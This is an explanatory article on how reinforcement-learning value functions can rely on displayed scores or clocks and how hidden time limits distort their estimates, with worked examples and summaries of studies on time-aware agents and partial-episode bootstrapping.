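# Value functions that rely on displayed scores, clocks and hidden time limits

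## What does a value function estimate, and when is a score or a clock a misleading cue?

A value function is a trained estimate of how much more reward an agent will collect. It is used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Many programs that learn to play video games or control simulated robots have one, and a related kind of network scores videos of real robots for progress on a task. During training, the estimate helps determine which actions the agent will repeat. Afterwards, researchers sometimes treat it as evidence of what the agent expects.

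That reading can mislead, because a value function may predict well when its network has merely learned to use a displayed score or a clock, which track progress but don't cause future reward. Its estimates can also be wrong because training cuts off each episode at a time limit that the agent never sees. Both errors stem from what a value function estimates and how it learns.

### Reward, return and value

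*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard setup, in which an agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as the image on a game screen or a robot's joint angles. It chooses an action using its policy, a rule that maps what it has observed to an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward. An episode is one run of this process from start to finish, such as a single game.

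The return is the sum of future rewards from a given moment, usually with later rewards discounted:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Only the immediate reward counts if γ = 0, while all rewards count equally if γ = 1, which is safe when the episode is sure to end. Another interpretation of 1 − γ is the chance that the interaction stops at the next step, so an agent that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.95 looks about two seconds ahead.

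The value of an environment state s is the expected return from it, V(s) = E[G_t | s_t = s]. The expectation averages over chance events and the agent's own choices, so value depends on the policy. For example, the same chess position is worth more to a strong player than to a weak one.

Murphy's smallest example is a column of three cells with a reward of 1 for stepping off the bottom and no other rewards. For an agent that heads straight down with γ = 0.9, the cells are worth 1, 0.9 and 0.81, counting from the bottom. With γ = 1, all three are worth 1, so their values no longer depend on the distance to the goal.

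Nobody can write such a table by hand for a game or a robot, so a neural network learns to produce the number. The network computes it from the observation rather than from the state used in the definition, and much of what follows depends on the difference between the two.

### How the estimate learns

The simplest method is to play an episode to its end, add up the rewards that followed each observation, and move the estimate for that observation towards the total. These totals vary a good deal from one episode to the next, because each is a sum of many chance outcomes. Most methods therefore use bootstrapping, which updates a value estimate towards the next reward plus the estimate for the next state. The one-step target is

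r + γV(s′)

where s′ is the state that follows s. The update moves V(s) some fraction of the way to this target. In the three-cell column, with all estimates at zero to begin with, the first arrival at the goal teaches the agent that the bottom cell is worth 1. A later visit to the middle cell gives a target of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and a later visit to the top cell gives 0.81. Value spreads backwards one step at a time. Mistakes spread by the same route, since an estimate that is too high in one state raises the targets for every state that leads to it.

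Many agents have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates value during training. The advantage links the two by measuring how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in the same situation. It equals Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and then following the policy. The quantity r + γV(s′) − V(s) is a rough single-step estimate of the advantage. Training makes the action more likely if this estimate is positive and less likely if it is negative.

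After training, the actor can run without the critic, but the critic still outputs a number, called a value reading, for any observation it is given. Murphy notes that designers often give the actor and critic a single shared network with two outputs. Features that training has shaped for predicting value are then also available for choosing actions. The two outputs can use these features differently, so an odd value reading is only indirect evidence about behaviour.

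### How episodes end, and what the agent cannot see

An episode can end by termination or truncation, and the value function needs to treat the two differently. Termination happens when an event in the task itself, such as a fall or a win, ends the episode and no further reward is possible. Truncation happens when something outside the task, usually a time limit, stops an episode that could have continued. In *Gymnasium*, Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) describe how the widely used library of that name reports the two events separately, which its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly do. After a termination, the value of what follows is zero, so the one-step target is just r. After a truncation, the target remains r + γV(s′), which uses the critic's estimate in place of the rewards the agent could still have collected.

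Their illustration is a race over a fixed number of laps. If crossing the line terminates the episode, an agent loses nothing by crossing it at a speed that would put the car into the wall a second later. If the finish only truncates the episode, the agent has an incentive to drive as though the race continued, so it gives up some time on the last lap to stay on the road. The correct values near the finish therefore differ between the two cases, even though the track and the cars are the same.

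The other complication is partial observability, which means that an observation does not settle which state the agent is in. In a maze, the same view of a door may occur in a dozen different places. This is called state aliasing. An agent that relies only on the current observation must use one value estimate for all of these states, and that estimate can at best be some average of their values. Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) point out in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* that learning a value function may then be ill-posed, because a single observation can belong to states with different values. Remembering earlier observations helps in the maze, since the agent can tell the doors apart by the route it took to reach them.

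*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) points out that in a task with a fixed end, two moments that differ only in the time remaining look the same to an agent without a clock, which makes its value estimates less accurate. Showing a clock on the screen solves this problem, but in other tasks the same clock is a misleading cue that the network can rely on.

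### Score, clock and cause

A displayed score records past reward, and a clock records elapsed time. Normally neither affects the rewards still to come. If someone changed only the score's digits on the screen in the middle of a game, the ball, the enemies and the remaining points would stay where they were. But both numbers rise as the agent advances, and advancing usually leaves less reward to collect, so the score predicts the remaining reward without affecting it.

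This makes the score a spurious cue, an input that predicts return in training but would stop predicting it if the setting changed, because it does not itself affect future reward. An intervention, which changes one part of the input or environment and holds the rest fixed, can test whether a cue is spurious. If changing the cue alone does not change the true return, a value function that relies on the cue will give wrong estimates once the cue stops tracking progress. Some arcade games, however, give an extra life at a certain score, so the running total in the machine's memory does affect later reward, though the digits on the screen still do not.

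Zhang and colleagues formalize this idea for a family of environments that share underlying states and dynamics but differ in their observations. They assume that each observation identifies its state and that the environments differ by interventions on single variables. Under these assumptions, the causal ancestors of reward are enough to model return in every environment in the family. These ancestors are the variables on which reward directly depends and everything that influences those variables at earlier steps. In CartPole, a simulated cart balancing a pole, the cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the current reward. Predicting return also requires their velocities, which determine where the cart and pole will be next. A score display is not one of the causal ancestors because it is an effect of reward.

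In *OCAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction by hand for Atari games. Their software classes the score and the number of lives as display elements that show how the player is performing. It has an option to filter them out, although the researchers say that learning agents should in principle be able to ignore them. The number of lives is a doubtful member of that class here, because the icons have no effect on the game but the number of lives they show limits how much longer it can last.

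A clock can be a useful or a misleading cue, depending on the task. A football match ends after a set time, and a team with two minutes left can expect fewer further goals than a team with forty. The remaining time determines how many more steps can yield reward, so a value function should use it. For such tasks, Pardo and colleagues write value as a function of the state and the remaining time, v(s, T − t), where T is the time limit and t is the time elapsed. They add that elapsed time works equally well if the limit never varies, since the remaining time can be calculated from it. A clock that counts up is therefore a sound input only while the limit is the same as it was in training.

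In other tasks, the time limit is there only to make training easier. A simulated walking robot may restart every thousand steps so that it meets a variety of situations, even though its designers want it to walk indefinitely. The clock then has no bearing on the reward available in the task itself. The clock is also a spurious cue when an episode ends because the agent reaches a place or finishes a job, and the clock happens to show a similar time whenever the agent does so.

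*Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues, 2024) describes a toy environment with three states, 0, 1 and 2. The agent sees a noisy image of the state's number, with the time printed clearly at the top right. Only state 2 gives a reward. The best policy goes from 0 to 1 to 2 and then alternates between 1 and 2 forever. With γ = 0.9, this makes state 2 worth about 5.26 and state 1 about 4.74, whatever the time. The paper says a good agent should recognise the numeral and ignore the time. But an agent that always starts in state 0 and follows the best policy will be in state 2 at every odd step from the third onwards. From that step on, whether the clock is odd or even predicts value perfectly, and the clock is easier to read than the noisy numeral.

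The correlation in that example exists only because the agent behaves so regularly. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) calls the general problem policy confounding. An agent's policy influences both what it has observed and what it will observe, and this can create correlations between rewards and observations that do not cause them. Suau reports analytical and experimental evidence that training with the advantage function weakens the effect, because it gives less weight to the state-action pairs that the current policy already favours. The benefit is better performance away from the agents' usual trajectories. This does not guarantee that the critic's estimates are accurate, since the critic may have learned them from the same narrow run of experience.

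Hüyük and colleagues also distinguish between two failures, one where a network encodes an irrelevant feature alongside the relevant ones and one where it encodes only the irrelevant feature. They are concerned with choosing actions, but the distinction also applies to estimating value. A critic that represents both the clock and the agent's position could in principle learn to weight them differently, but it can't do this if it represents only the clock.

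### Why the training data do not settle it

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a simple formal scheme, prompted in part by an agent for the game Sonic the Hedgehog that attended to the on-screen score and timer. They write the observation in level θ as

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

The function f turns the underlying state into features common to every level, such as the positions of the player and the monsters. The function g_θ turns it into features specific to one level, such as the background, and h combines the two sets of features into what the agent sees. Both sets can carry full information about the state, so within a single level an agent can use either to work out where it is.

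Their mathematical case uses linear control, in which the action is a weighted sum of the inputs. With one training level there is a whole family of optimal policies, which put a share α of the weight on the invariant features and 1 − α on the level-specific ones, for any α. These are policies, but the algebra is the same for a linear value function. Let V_f be the value read off the invariant features and V_g the value read off the level-specific ones. In the training level both are correct, and so is

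αV_f + (1 − α)V_g

for every α. The training error is zero throughout the family. In a new level V_f remains correct and V_g in general does not, so only α = 1 is safe, and nothing in the data from the first level singles it out.

The learning procedure does not reliably find it either. Song and colleagues prove for a one-step version of their control problem that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, cannot remove the level-specific component. Training on more levels helps, because a solution that uses level-specific features must then fit all of them at once. When the researchers showed networks only the level-specific features of a linear control task, a small convolutional network could memorise 30 levels but not 50, and the largest of the three networks they tried could not memorise even two. Larger networks therefore do not always rely more on such features.

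This remedy suits scores and clocks less well than backgrounds. A background changes from level to level, but a score display may look the same and rise with progress in every level. Adding a hundred levels with new scenery does not separate score from progress if each level awards the same total, so the training set has to include cases in which the two diverge. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that one training environment may not be enough to find the smallest set of causal variables, and that several are enough only if they differ in the right ways.

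### The corridor game

The ambiguity appears in a small game where an agent walks down a corridor of ten cells and earns one point for each cell it passes. The screen shows the agent's position (the number of cells passed), the score, and a clock that advances by one at every step. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). In training, the agent starts at the beginning with score and clock at zero and moves forward at every step, and the episode terminates when it has passed the tenth cell.

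| Steps taken | Position | Score | Clock | Return still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 (end) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Here, the agent's position determines its future reward because it fixes how many cells are left, and each of those cells gives one point. The score only totals what the agent has already earned, and the clock doesn't affect when the episode ends. If the rules ended the episode at the tenth tick regardless of position, the clock would also be a legitimate input.

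The value functions "10 minus position", "10 minus score" and "10 minus clock" all fit the training episodes perfectly, and bootstrapping does not distinguish between them. After four steps, each gives 6. The next reward is 1 and each gives 5 for the following state, so the one-step target is 1 + 5 = 6 and the error is zero. Using the full return does not help either, because the remaining rewards add up to 6.

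A value function that uses a mixture of the three numbers fits just as well. If a linear value function receives the three numbers as inputs and starts with all its weights at zero, each update changes their weights equally, because the inputs are always equal, and it ends up computing 10 minus their average. A deep network that works from the pixels has no such symmetry, so how heavily it relies on each number depends on its architecture, its initial weights and how easily it can pick that number out of the picture.

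## What happens to value estimates when an episode ends at a limit the agent cannot see?

If the corridor game ended at a fixed tick instead of at the tenth cell, an agent that could not see the clock would have to give the same estimate to situations worth different amounts.

### Conflicting targets

For tasks with a fixed end, Pardo and colleagues describe the environment as a stack of T copies of itself, one for each time step up to the limit T. Every action moves the agent into the next copy, and the last copy leads only to a terminal state. Only a time-aware agent, which receives the remaining time as an input, can tell the copies apart.

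The error enters through the one-step target. Suppose the agent moves from state s to state s′, receives reward r, and has no clock. Its target for V(s) is

r, if time ran out on that step
r + γV(s′), otherwise

The same state therefore receives two different targets, and the agent cannot tell from its observations which one applies. The estimate settles at their average, weighted by how often each occurs.

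These weights depend on the agent's own behaviour. Pardo and colleagues give the example of an agent that stays in its starting state for a whole episode. One step in T from that state ends the episode, so the apparent chance of termination there is 1/T. If the agent always leaves the starting state at once, the apparent chance is zero. The learned value of the starting state therefore differs between the two cases, even though the rules are the same. Stored experience also goes out of date as the agent's behaviour changes, because it reflects timeouts under earlier behaviour.

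A similar conflict can arise mid-episode. Liu and Jing (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, study agents whose upper level of control sets a new subgoal every H steps for the lower level to pursue. A subgoal with nine steps left has a different value from the same subgoal with one step left. Liu and Jing therefore learn a separate value for each number of remaining steps. With H = 10, for example, the value for six remaining steps bootstraps from the value for five.

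### A worked example with 100 steps

Consider a task that pays a reward of 1 at every step and always ends after T = 100 steps. All its states look alike, the agent's actions make no difference, and γ = 0.99. With k steps left, counting the current one, the return is

1 + γ + … + γ^(k−1) = (1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ) = 100 × (1 − 0.99^k)

A time-aware value function can learn this formula exactly. Its estimate starts at 63.4, falls to 39.5 with 50 steps left and 9.6 with 10 left, and is 1 at the last step.

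A clock-blind value function has to use one number V throughout. If it learns by averaging the returns that followed each step, V is the mean of the formula over k = 1 to 100, which is 37.2. If it learns by one-step bootstrapping, 99 of every 100 targets are 1 + 0.99V and the remaining one is 1. The estimate stops moving when it equals the average target:

V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V, so V = 1 / (1 − 0.9801) ≈ 50.3

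Neither number stays close to the agent's expected return for long. The bootstrapped estimate is too low for the first 31 steps and too high for the other 69, and at the last step it is 50.3 when only a reward of 1 remains. Any other constant would also be off by at least 31.2 at either the first step, where the expected return is 63.4, or the last, where it is 1.

These comparisons assume that the limit belongs to the task. If designers added it only to restart training, and the agent will later run indefinitely, the correct value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 at every step and both clock-blind estimates are far too low. This form of the error still concerns people who train robots. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), on legged robots, warns that treating timeouts as failures biases the critic's targets because it drops future value at the cut-off. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via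 Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) uses the term "truncation bias" for the related mistake of assuming that a robot stopped by a timeout would never have reached its goal. The resulting value functions underestimate how good the policy is.

### Why averaging and bootstrapping disagree

The two clock-blind methods use the same episodes, so differences in data do not explain the gap between their estimates of 37.2 and 50.3. The average of observed returns is correct for a step picked at random from an episode, when an average of 50.5 steps remain, including the current one.

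One-step bootstrapping uses the next reward plus V in place of a whole return, and V is again the estimate for a typical moment. An agent that has survived one step is one step closer to the end, but the update assumes it has the same future as before. The result is the correct value for a different environment, in which each step has a 1 in 100 chance of being the last, regardless of how many came before. Episodes in that environment have an average of 100 steps left from any point, and about 37% of them run past 100 steps. The estimate of 50.3 therefore includes rewards from steps that no real episode reaches.

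Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024) prove the general version of this point in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*. They call the substitute environment the effective model. It treats each observation as a complete state and averages over the hidden states behind it, weighted by how often the agent visits them. One-step bootstrapping computes the value function of this effective model, while averaging returns gives a weighted average of the hidden states' true values. Machado's lecture slides on reinforcement learning make the same contrast for learning from a fixed batch of data, where averaging returns minimises the squared error on the observed returns and one-step bootstrapping gives the correct values for a model fitted to the data.

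Many algorithms use a parameter λ to mix one-step bootstrapping (λ = 0) with complete returns (λ = 1). In the 100-step task, λ = 0.9 gives an estimate of 48.1. If observations identify the state, every λ leads to the same value function. Allen and colleagues prove that the difference between the value functions for two settings of λ, which they call the λ-discrepancy, is almost always non-zero in a broad class of partially observable environments. They use it to detect missing information without knowing what is missing. In the 100-step task, the discrepancy between λ = 0 and λ = 1 is 13.0, and adding the remaining time to the agent's input would reduce it to zero.

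### The Last Moment problem

In the 100-step task, the agent's actions make no difference, so a wrong value estimate doesn't reduce its reward. Pardo and colleagues designed a small task, the Last Moment problem, in which not seeing the clock does reduce the agent's reward. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, and each further step there gives a reward of -1. The episode ends after T steps.

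The best plan is to stay until the final step and then jump, for a total reward of 1. With T = 10, jumping one step earlier gives 0 and jumping immediately gives −8. A time-aware agent can learn to wait, but an agent that sees only "A" cannot tell the tenth step from the first. Pardo and colleagues conclude that its best feasible policy is never to jump, which earns 0.

The value of jumping in this task also depends on how often the agent jumps. If it jumps rarely, its jumps are spread evenly across the ten steps and the average return from jumping, without discounting, is −3.5. If it jumps whenever it can, every jump comes at the first step and the average is −8. Both averages are accurate for the same action in what looks like the same state, but neither reflects the return of 1 from jumping at the right moment.

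### Value that leaks out of reach

Pardo and colleagues use their Two-Goal Gridworld to show how bootstrapping can assign value to rewards that the agent has no time to collect. Reaching one corner of the grid gives a reward of 50, and reaching the opposite corner gives 20. Each move gives a reward of −1, and staying put gives 0. An episode starts in a random cell and ends at a goal or after three steps. The agent takes random actions and learns a table of action values with γ = 0.99. It uses Q-learning, a bootstrapping method whose target assumes that the agent will next take the action with the highest estimated value.

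A cell next to the larger goal is worth 50 − 1 = 49 however much time is left, since one move is always possible. From a cell further away, the agent may have one, two or three steps left. In a third of cases the move uses up the last step and the target is just −1. In the other two-thirds the target includes the value of the next cell:

v(s) = 2/3 × (−1 + 0.99 × best neighbour) + 1/3 × (−1) = −1 + 0.66 × best neighbour

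Applying this rule repeatedly gives the clock-blind column below. The columns of correct values follow from the rewards, assuming the smaller goal is too far away to matter.

| Moves to the larger goal | Correct value with three steps left | Clock-blind estimate | Correct value with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 47.5 | 31.3 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 46.0 | 19.7 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 12.0 | 44.6 |

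For an agent at the start of an episode, the clock-blind estimate is too low two or three moves from the goal and too high four moves away. There it is 12.0, although an episode allows only three moves and the best choice is to stay put. The value reaches that cell through a chain of one-step updates, each possible in some episode, though no episode contains the whole chain. The agent therefore always heads for the closest goal, even when it can't arrive in time. Pardo and colleagues note that methods using complete returns avoid this overestimate, because no complete return from that cell includes the reward of 50. Such methods would still fail at the Last Moment problem.

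The best policy in this gridworld doesn't require a clock. Every episode starts with three steps left, so the agent could move toward a worthwhile goal from cells within three moves of it and stay put elsewhere. The agent could represent this policy, but its value estimates lead it to a worse one.

*Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) measures this kind of loss exactly in a control problem where the hidden quantity is a second moving variable rather than the time. The agent sees and controls one variable, which the hidden one continually disturbs. The best policy that uses only the visible variable is 10.4% worse on the control objective than the ideal controller, but the standard actor-critic update settles on a policy that is 35% worse than that best available policy. The critic's estimates fold the effects of the hidden variable into those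 of the visible one. At the best available policy, its estimated value curve is about fifteen times too sharp (a curvature of 16.7 against a true 1.11). Six simulated runs that started at that policy all moved away from it.

Gözel finds that when the critic looks further ahead before it bootstraps, learning settles on the best available policy again. This only partly fixes the time-limit problem. Looking ahead to the end of the episode would remove the leakage in the gridworld, but in the 100-step task it changes the estimate from 50.3 to 37.2 and still gives a hundred different situations the same value.

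### The flat curve on InvertedPendulum

Pardo and colleagues also observed the averaging in a neural network. They trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm, on InvertedPendulum, a simulated task in which a cart balances a pole. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step the pole stays up, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. A well-balanced pole looks much the same at step 100 as at step 900, so the observation contains little information about the time.

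The time-aware agent learned value estimates that fall towards the end of the episode, as they should, exponentially with γ = 0.99 and in a straight line with γ = 1. The agent without a clock learned more slowly, and its estimates approached an average that was the same at every time step.

We can use the formulas from the 100-step task to estimate how wrong such a line would be for an agent that never drops the pole. With γ = 0.99, averaging returns gives 90.1 and one-step bootstrapping gives 91.0. The correct value stays above 90 until about 230 steps from the end, so the flat line is within ten points of the correct value for roughly three-quarters of the episode. After that the gap widens, and at the last step the estimate is about 90 too high. With γ = 1, the correct value falls steadily from 1,000 to 1, so a constant estimate is badly wrong for most of the episode.

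The value estimates of an agent that cannot see the clock stay flat as the end of the episode approaches. Training produces this pattern when the input contains no information about time, so it is not evidence that the agent expects to keep balancing indefinitely.

### Why the error often stays hidden

Agents without clocks still often perform well, and Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons. The simplest is that the limit may be so long that agents rarely reach it. They cite Atari games, where the usual limit was five minutes of play. A long limit also makes timeouts a small share of the targets, even when every episode ends in one.

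Strong discounting has a similar effect, because rewards beyond the limit then contribute little to the return. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a standard bound for this. If the largest possible reward per step is r_max, everything more than n steps away is worth at most

r_max × γ^n / (1 − γ)

With r_max = 1, this bound drops below 1 after 22 steps if γ = 0.9 and after 459 steps if γ = 0.99. The table below shows the same calculation for the task with a reward of 1 per step, using different limits and discount factors.

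| Limit T | γ | Correct value at the first step | Average of returns | One-step bootstrapping | Value with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 63.4 | 37.2 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 100.0 | 90.1 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 50.5 | 100 | infinite |

The conflict matters little in the first and third rows, where the limit is long compared with the agent's effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. It is worst without discounting. Pardo and colleagues report that with γ = 1, PPO without the clock as an input often diverged drastically. The bootstrapped estimate of 100 in the last row is correct only at the first step, because it stays at 100 until the episode ends.

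An inaccurate critic can also leave the agent's choices unchanged. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Pardo and colleagues add that the advantages of the available actions may keep the same relationship to one another despite the confusion. The 100-step task shows how this could happen. With V = 50.3 everywhere, the one-step estimate of the advantage, r + γV(s′) − V(s), is about 0.5 on every step but the last, where it is 1 − 50.3 = −49.3. Training therefore penalises whichever action the agent took last. If any action was equally likely to come last, the penalties even out across actions over many episodes, adding noise to training without favouring a particular action.

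In the largest test, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated-robot tasks to compare design choices. Treating timeouts separately from real terminations seemed to make no difference to performance, which they attributed to the limit of 1,000 steps. They measured the reward the agents collected, so the result doesn't show that the critics were accurate. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports both reward and critic error for simulated legged robots. Without special treatment of timeouts, the robots could still learn to walk, but the critic's error was higher and the total reward was about 10–20% lower.

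The problem may also appear only late in training. A poor walking agent falls long before the limit, so its episodes end in genuine terminations. As it improves, more episodes reach the limit and the conflicting targets become more common. On two walking tasks, Walker2d and Humanoid, Pardo and colleagues found that agents without access to the time kept up with time-aware agents at first and then leveled off.

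### Substitutes for a clock

Pardo and colleagues' other reasons concern what the agent observes. The agent may rarely see the same state with different amounts of time left, or its observations may include something that tracks time, such as the distance it has travelled. A runner that always starts at the same place and moves at a steady speed can calculate the time left from its position. A stack of recent frames or a network with memory may also help.

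Such a substitute makes the value function more accurate in training, and the learning procedure has good reason to favour it. In the 100-step task, the best constant estimate, 37.2, has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 18.1. Suppose that the screen also displays the score. Since the agent earns 1 per step, the score equals the number of steps taken, and the value function can reduce its error to zero by computing

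V = 100 × (1 − 0.99^(100 − score))

Future reward here depends on the remaining time, and the displayed score is only a stand-in for it. If someone changed the display from 80 to 40 with 20 steps left, the value estimate would jump from 18.2 to 45.3, although the agent's prospects would be the same. Hiding the clock may therefore produce a value function that depends on the score, even in a task where future reward depends on time.

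An agent without a clock can also track time through its own actions. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) trained agents to watch an interval of between 10 and 100 frames and then wait for the same length of time before looking at a target. One type of agent had no memory and no clock, so its network could respond only to the current image. It still learned the task, but less accurately than agents with memory. After the first signal it moved its gaze along a fixed path, and its position on the path indicated how much time had passed. The task rewarded accurate timing directly, so the result shows that a network without a clock can learn to track time, but not how often one will when timing is merely useful.

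More recent evidence comes from robot policies that learn by imitating demonstrations. These policies have no value function, but they can also rely on elapsed time instead of task progress. Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, studied a simulated robot that must repeat a movement a given number of times and then press a button. Its memory holds 32 frames, sampled evenly over the episode and stamped with their times. In the demonstrations for the two tasks, elapsed time alone predicts the number of completed repetitions 89% and 80% of the time. Adding two five-second pauses cut the robot's successes from 47 to 16 out of 50 on one task and from 44 to 10 on the other, mostly because it pressed the button too early.

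They then trained a version without time stamps. Changing the stamps had no effect on this version, as intended, but with pauses it still succeeded in only 21 and 14 of 50 episodes. The memory samples frames evenly over time, so even without time stamps, a longer pause fills more of the 32 places. Inserting blocks of identical frames into memory without any pause also reduced the robot's success, and longer blocks reduced it more. Filling the same places with copies of frames from real work did not reduce success. It is still unknown which feature of the uneventful frames affects the policy.

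## How should a time limit be handled, and what does the value then mean?

How to remove the conflicting targets depends on whether the time limit is part of the task. If it is, the agent should receive the remaining time as an input. If the limit exists only to restart training, the agent should keep bootstrapping when the limit cuts an episode short. These remedies produce value functions that predict different things, so a value is hard to interpret without knowing which remedy the designers used.

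### Two update rules

For tasks with a real deadline, Pardo and colleagues make the agent time-aware. After a step from s to s′ at time t, the target for V(s, T − t) is

r, if the episode ended for any reason, including the deadline
r + γV(s′, T − t − 1), otherwise

The target for the final step is still r alone, but it now applies to the value estimate for one remaining step. The same state with more time left has separate targets.

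For tasks without a deadline, they use partial-episode bootstrapping. The target for V(s) is

r, if the task itself ended the episode
r + γV(s′), otherwise, including at a timeout

In the 100-step task, the time-aware estimate falls from 63.4 to 1, while partial-episode bootstrapping gives 100 throughout. Both are correct, but the time-aware value is the expected return before the deadline, and the bootstrapped value is the expected return if the same behaviour continued indefinitely.

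A time-aware value is reliable only for limits like those in training. Suppose the limit increases from 100 steps to 200. An agent that receives the elapsed time would still estimate 39.5 after 50 steps, although 150 steps remain and the correct value is 77.9. An agent that receives the remaining time would have accurate information, but for the first half of the episode this input would be larger than any in its training, so its estimates might not be sensible. Training with a range of limits would reduce this problem.

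A bootstrapped value has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't account for a real deadline. If someone imposed a 100-step limit at deployment, the estimate would still be 100 at the last step, when only a reward of 1 remained.

Partial-episode bootstrapping also depends on the critic's accuracy at the time limit. With γ = 0.99, the estimate for the final state of a 300-step episode has a weight of 0.99^300, or about 0.05, in the starting value. In a 50-step episode its weight is about 0.61, so most of the starting value may come from an estimate rather than from observed rewards. If training never reaches the states after the limit, the critic has no data to correct that estimate. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend starting episodes from sufficiently varied states.

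### Agents that receive the remaining time

Pardo and colleagues trained PPO agents on 19 simulated control tasks, with and without the remaining time as an extra input, and repeated each run with ten random seeds. Episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps, or 50 in one task. The agents given the remaining time collected more reward on several tasks, and their advantage was greater with γ = 1 than with γ = 0.99.

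Their Queue of Cars problem shows why the best action can depend on the time left. A driver stuck behind a slow queue gets a reward of 1 for reaching an exit nine slots ahead. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward one slot. Overtaking has an 80% chance of moving it forward but a 10% chance of causing a collision, which ends the episode.

When the driver is one slot from the exit with one step left, overtaking is better because it succeeds with probability 0.8, compared with 0.5 for waiting. With two steps left, the driver should wait first and overtake only if the queue doesn't move. This succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90, while overtaking at both steps gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. The same slot is therefore worth 0.80 with one step left and 0.90 with two, before discounting. The time-aware PPO agent learned to adjust its risk-taking to both its position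 and the remaining time. Agents that weren't given the remaining time could learn only a fixed mixture of actions for each slot, and they settled on different suboptimal mixtures depending on the random seed.

The same ability has a less welcome effect in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. With a limit of 300 steps, the time-aware agent learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which Pardo and colleagues compare to a photo finish. The dive gains distance, and the fall that would follow does not reduce its reward because the episode is over. This is the best behaviour when only 300 steps count, but it would be a failure in a robot meant to keep moving.

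Making the critic time-aware also affects how an observer should interpret its value. Near the deadline, the value is low however the robot is moving, because little reward remains to collect. A low value could therefore mean that the robot is about to fall or that it is about to run out of time.

### Agents that bootstrap through the cut

Pardo and colleagues used partial-episode bootstrapping to train PPO agents on Hopper and Walker2d, two tasks in which a simulated robot should keep moving. Training episodes lasted at most 300 steps, but test episodes could run for a million. The agents did much better than standard PPO, which treated each timeout as the end of the task. One Hopper agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps hopped for at least a million steps, or two hours of simulated time.

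The result is less surprising given that a steady hopping gait repeats, so the robot is in much the same physical state at step 100,000 as at step 100. The critic can use what it learned from early steps to estimate the value of later ones. This would help less in a task that leads to new situations after the cut.

In another experiment, the agent controlled a ball that pushed a cube to a target. Each success earned a reward of 1 and moved the target elsewhere, so the task had no natural end. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. The agent trained with partial-episode bootstrapping reached far more targets than the one trained with standard PPO. This was a harder test of the method than hopping, because the rewards from later targets almost always lay beyond the training limit.

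In experience replay, an agent stores past steps in a buffer and learns from them repeatedly. An earlier study had found that large buffers badly slowed learning in a gridworld where each step gave a reward of −1 until the agent reached a goal. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this result with a limit of 200 steps. When they continued to bootstrap at timeouts, learning was much faster and buffer size made almost no difference.

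The harm in that gridworld seems to come from how the penalties are counted. If a timeout counts as a real ending, the target for the last state is −1, rather than −1 plus the penalties for the rest of the journey. This makes the state look better than it is, and a large buffer keeps many such examples from early, aimless wandering.

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, tested bootstrapping at timeouts with a different algorithm, TD3, an actor-critic method that learns from stored experience. They used simulated walking robots with a limit of 1,000 steps and averaged ten runs per setting. Performance improved significantly, most clearly on Ant, a four-legged robot, and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, where agents reach the time limit more readily. HalfCheetah has no rule that ends an episode after a fall, so every episode runs to the limit. Reda and colleagues caution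 that they tested only one algorithm, on fairly simple benchmarks.

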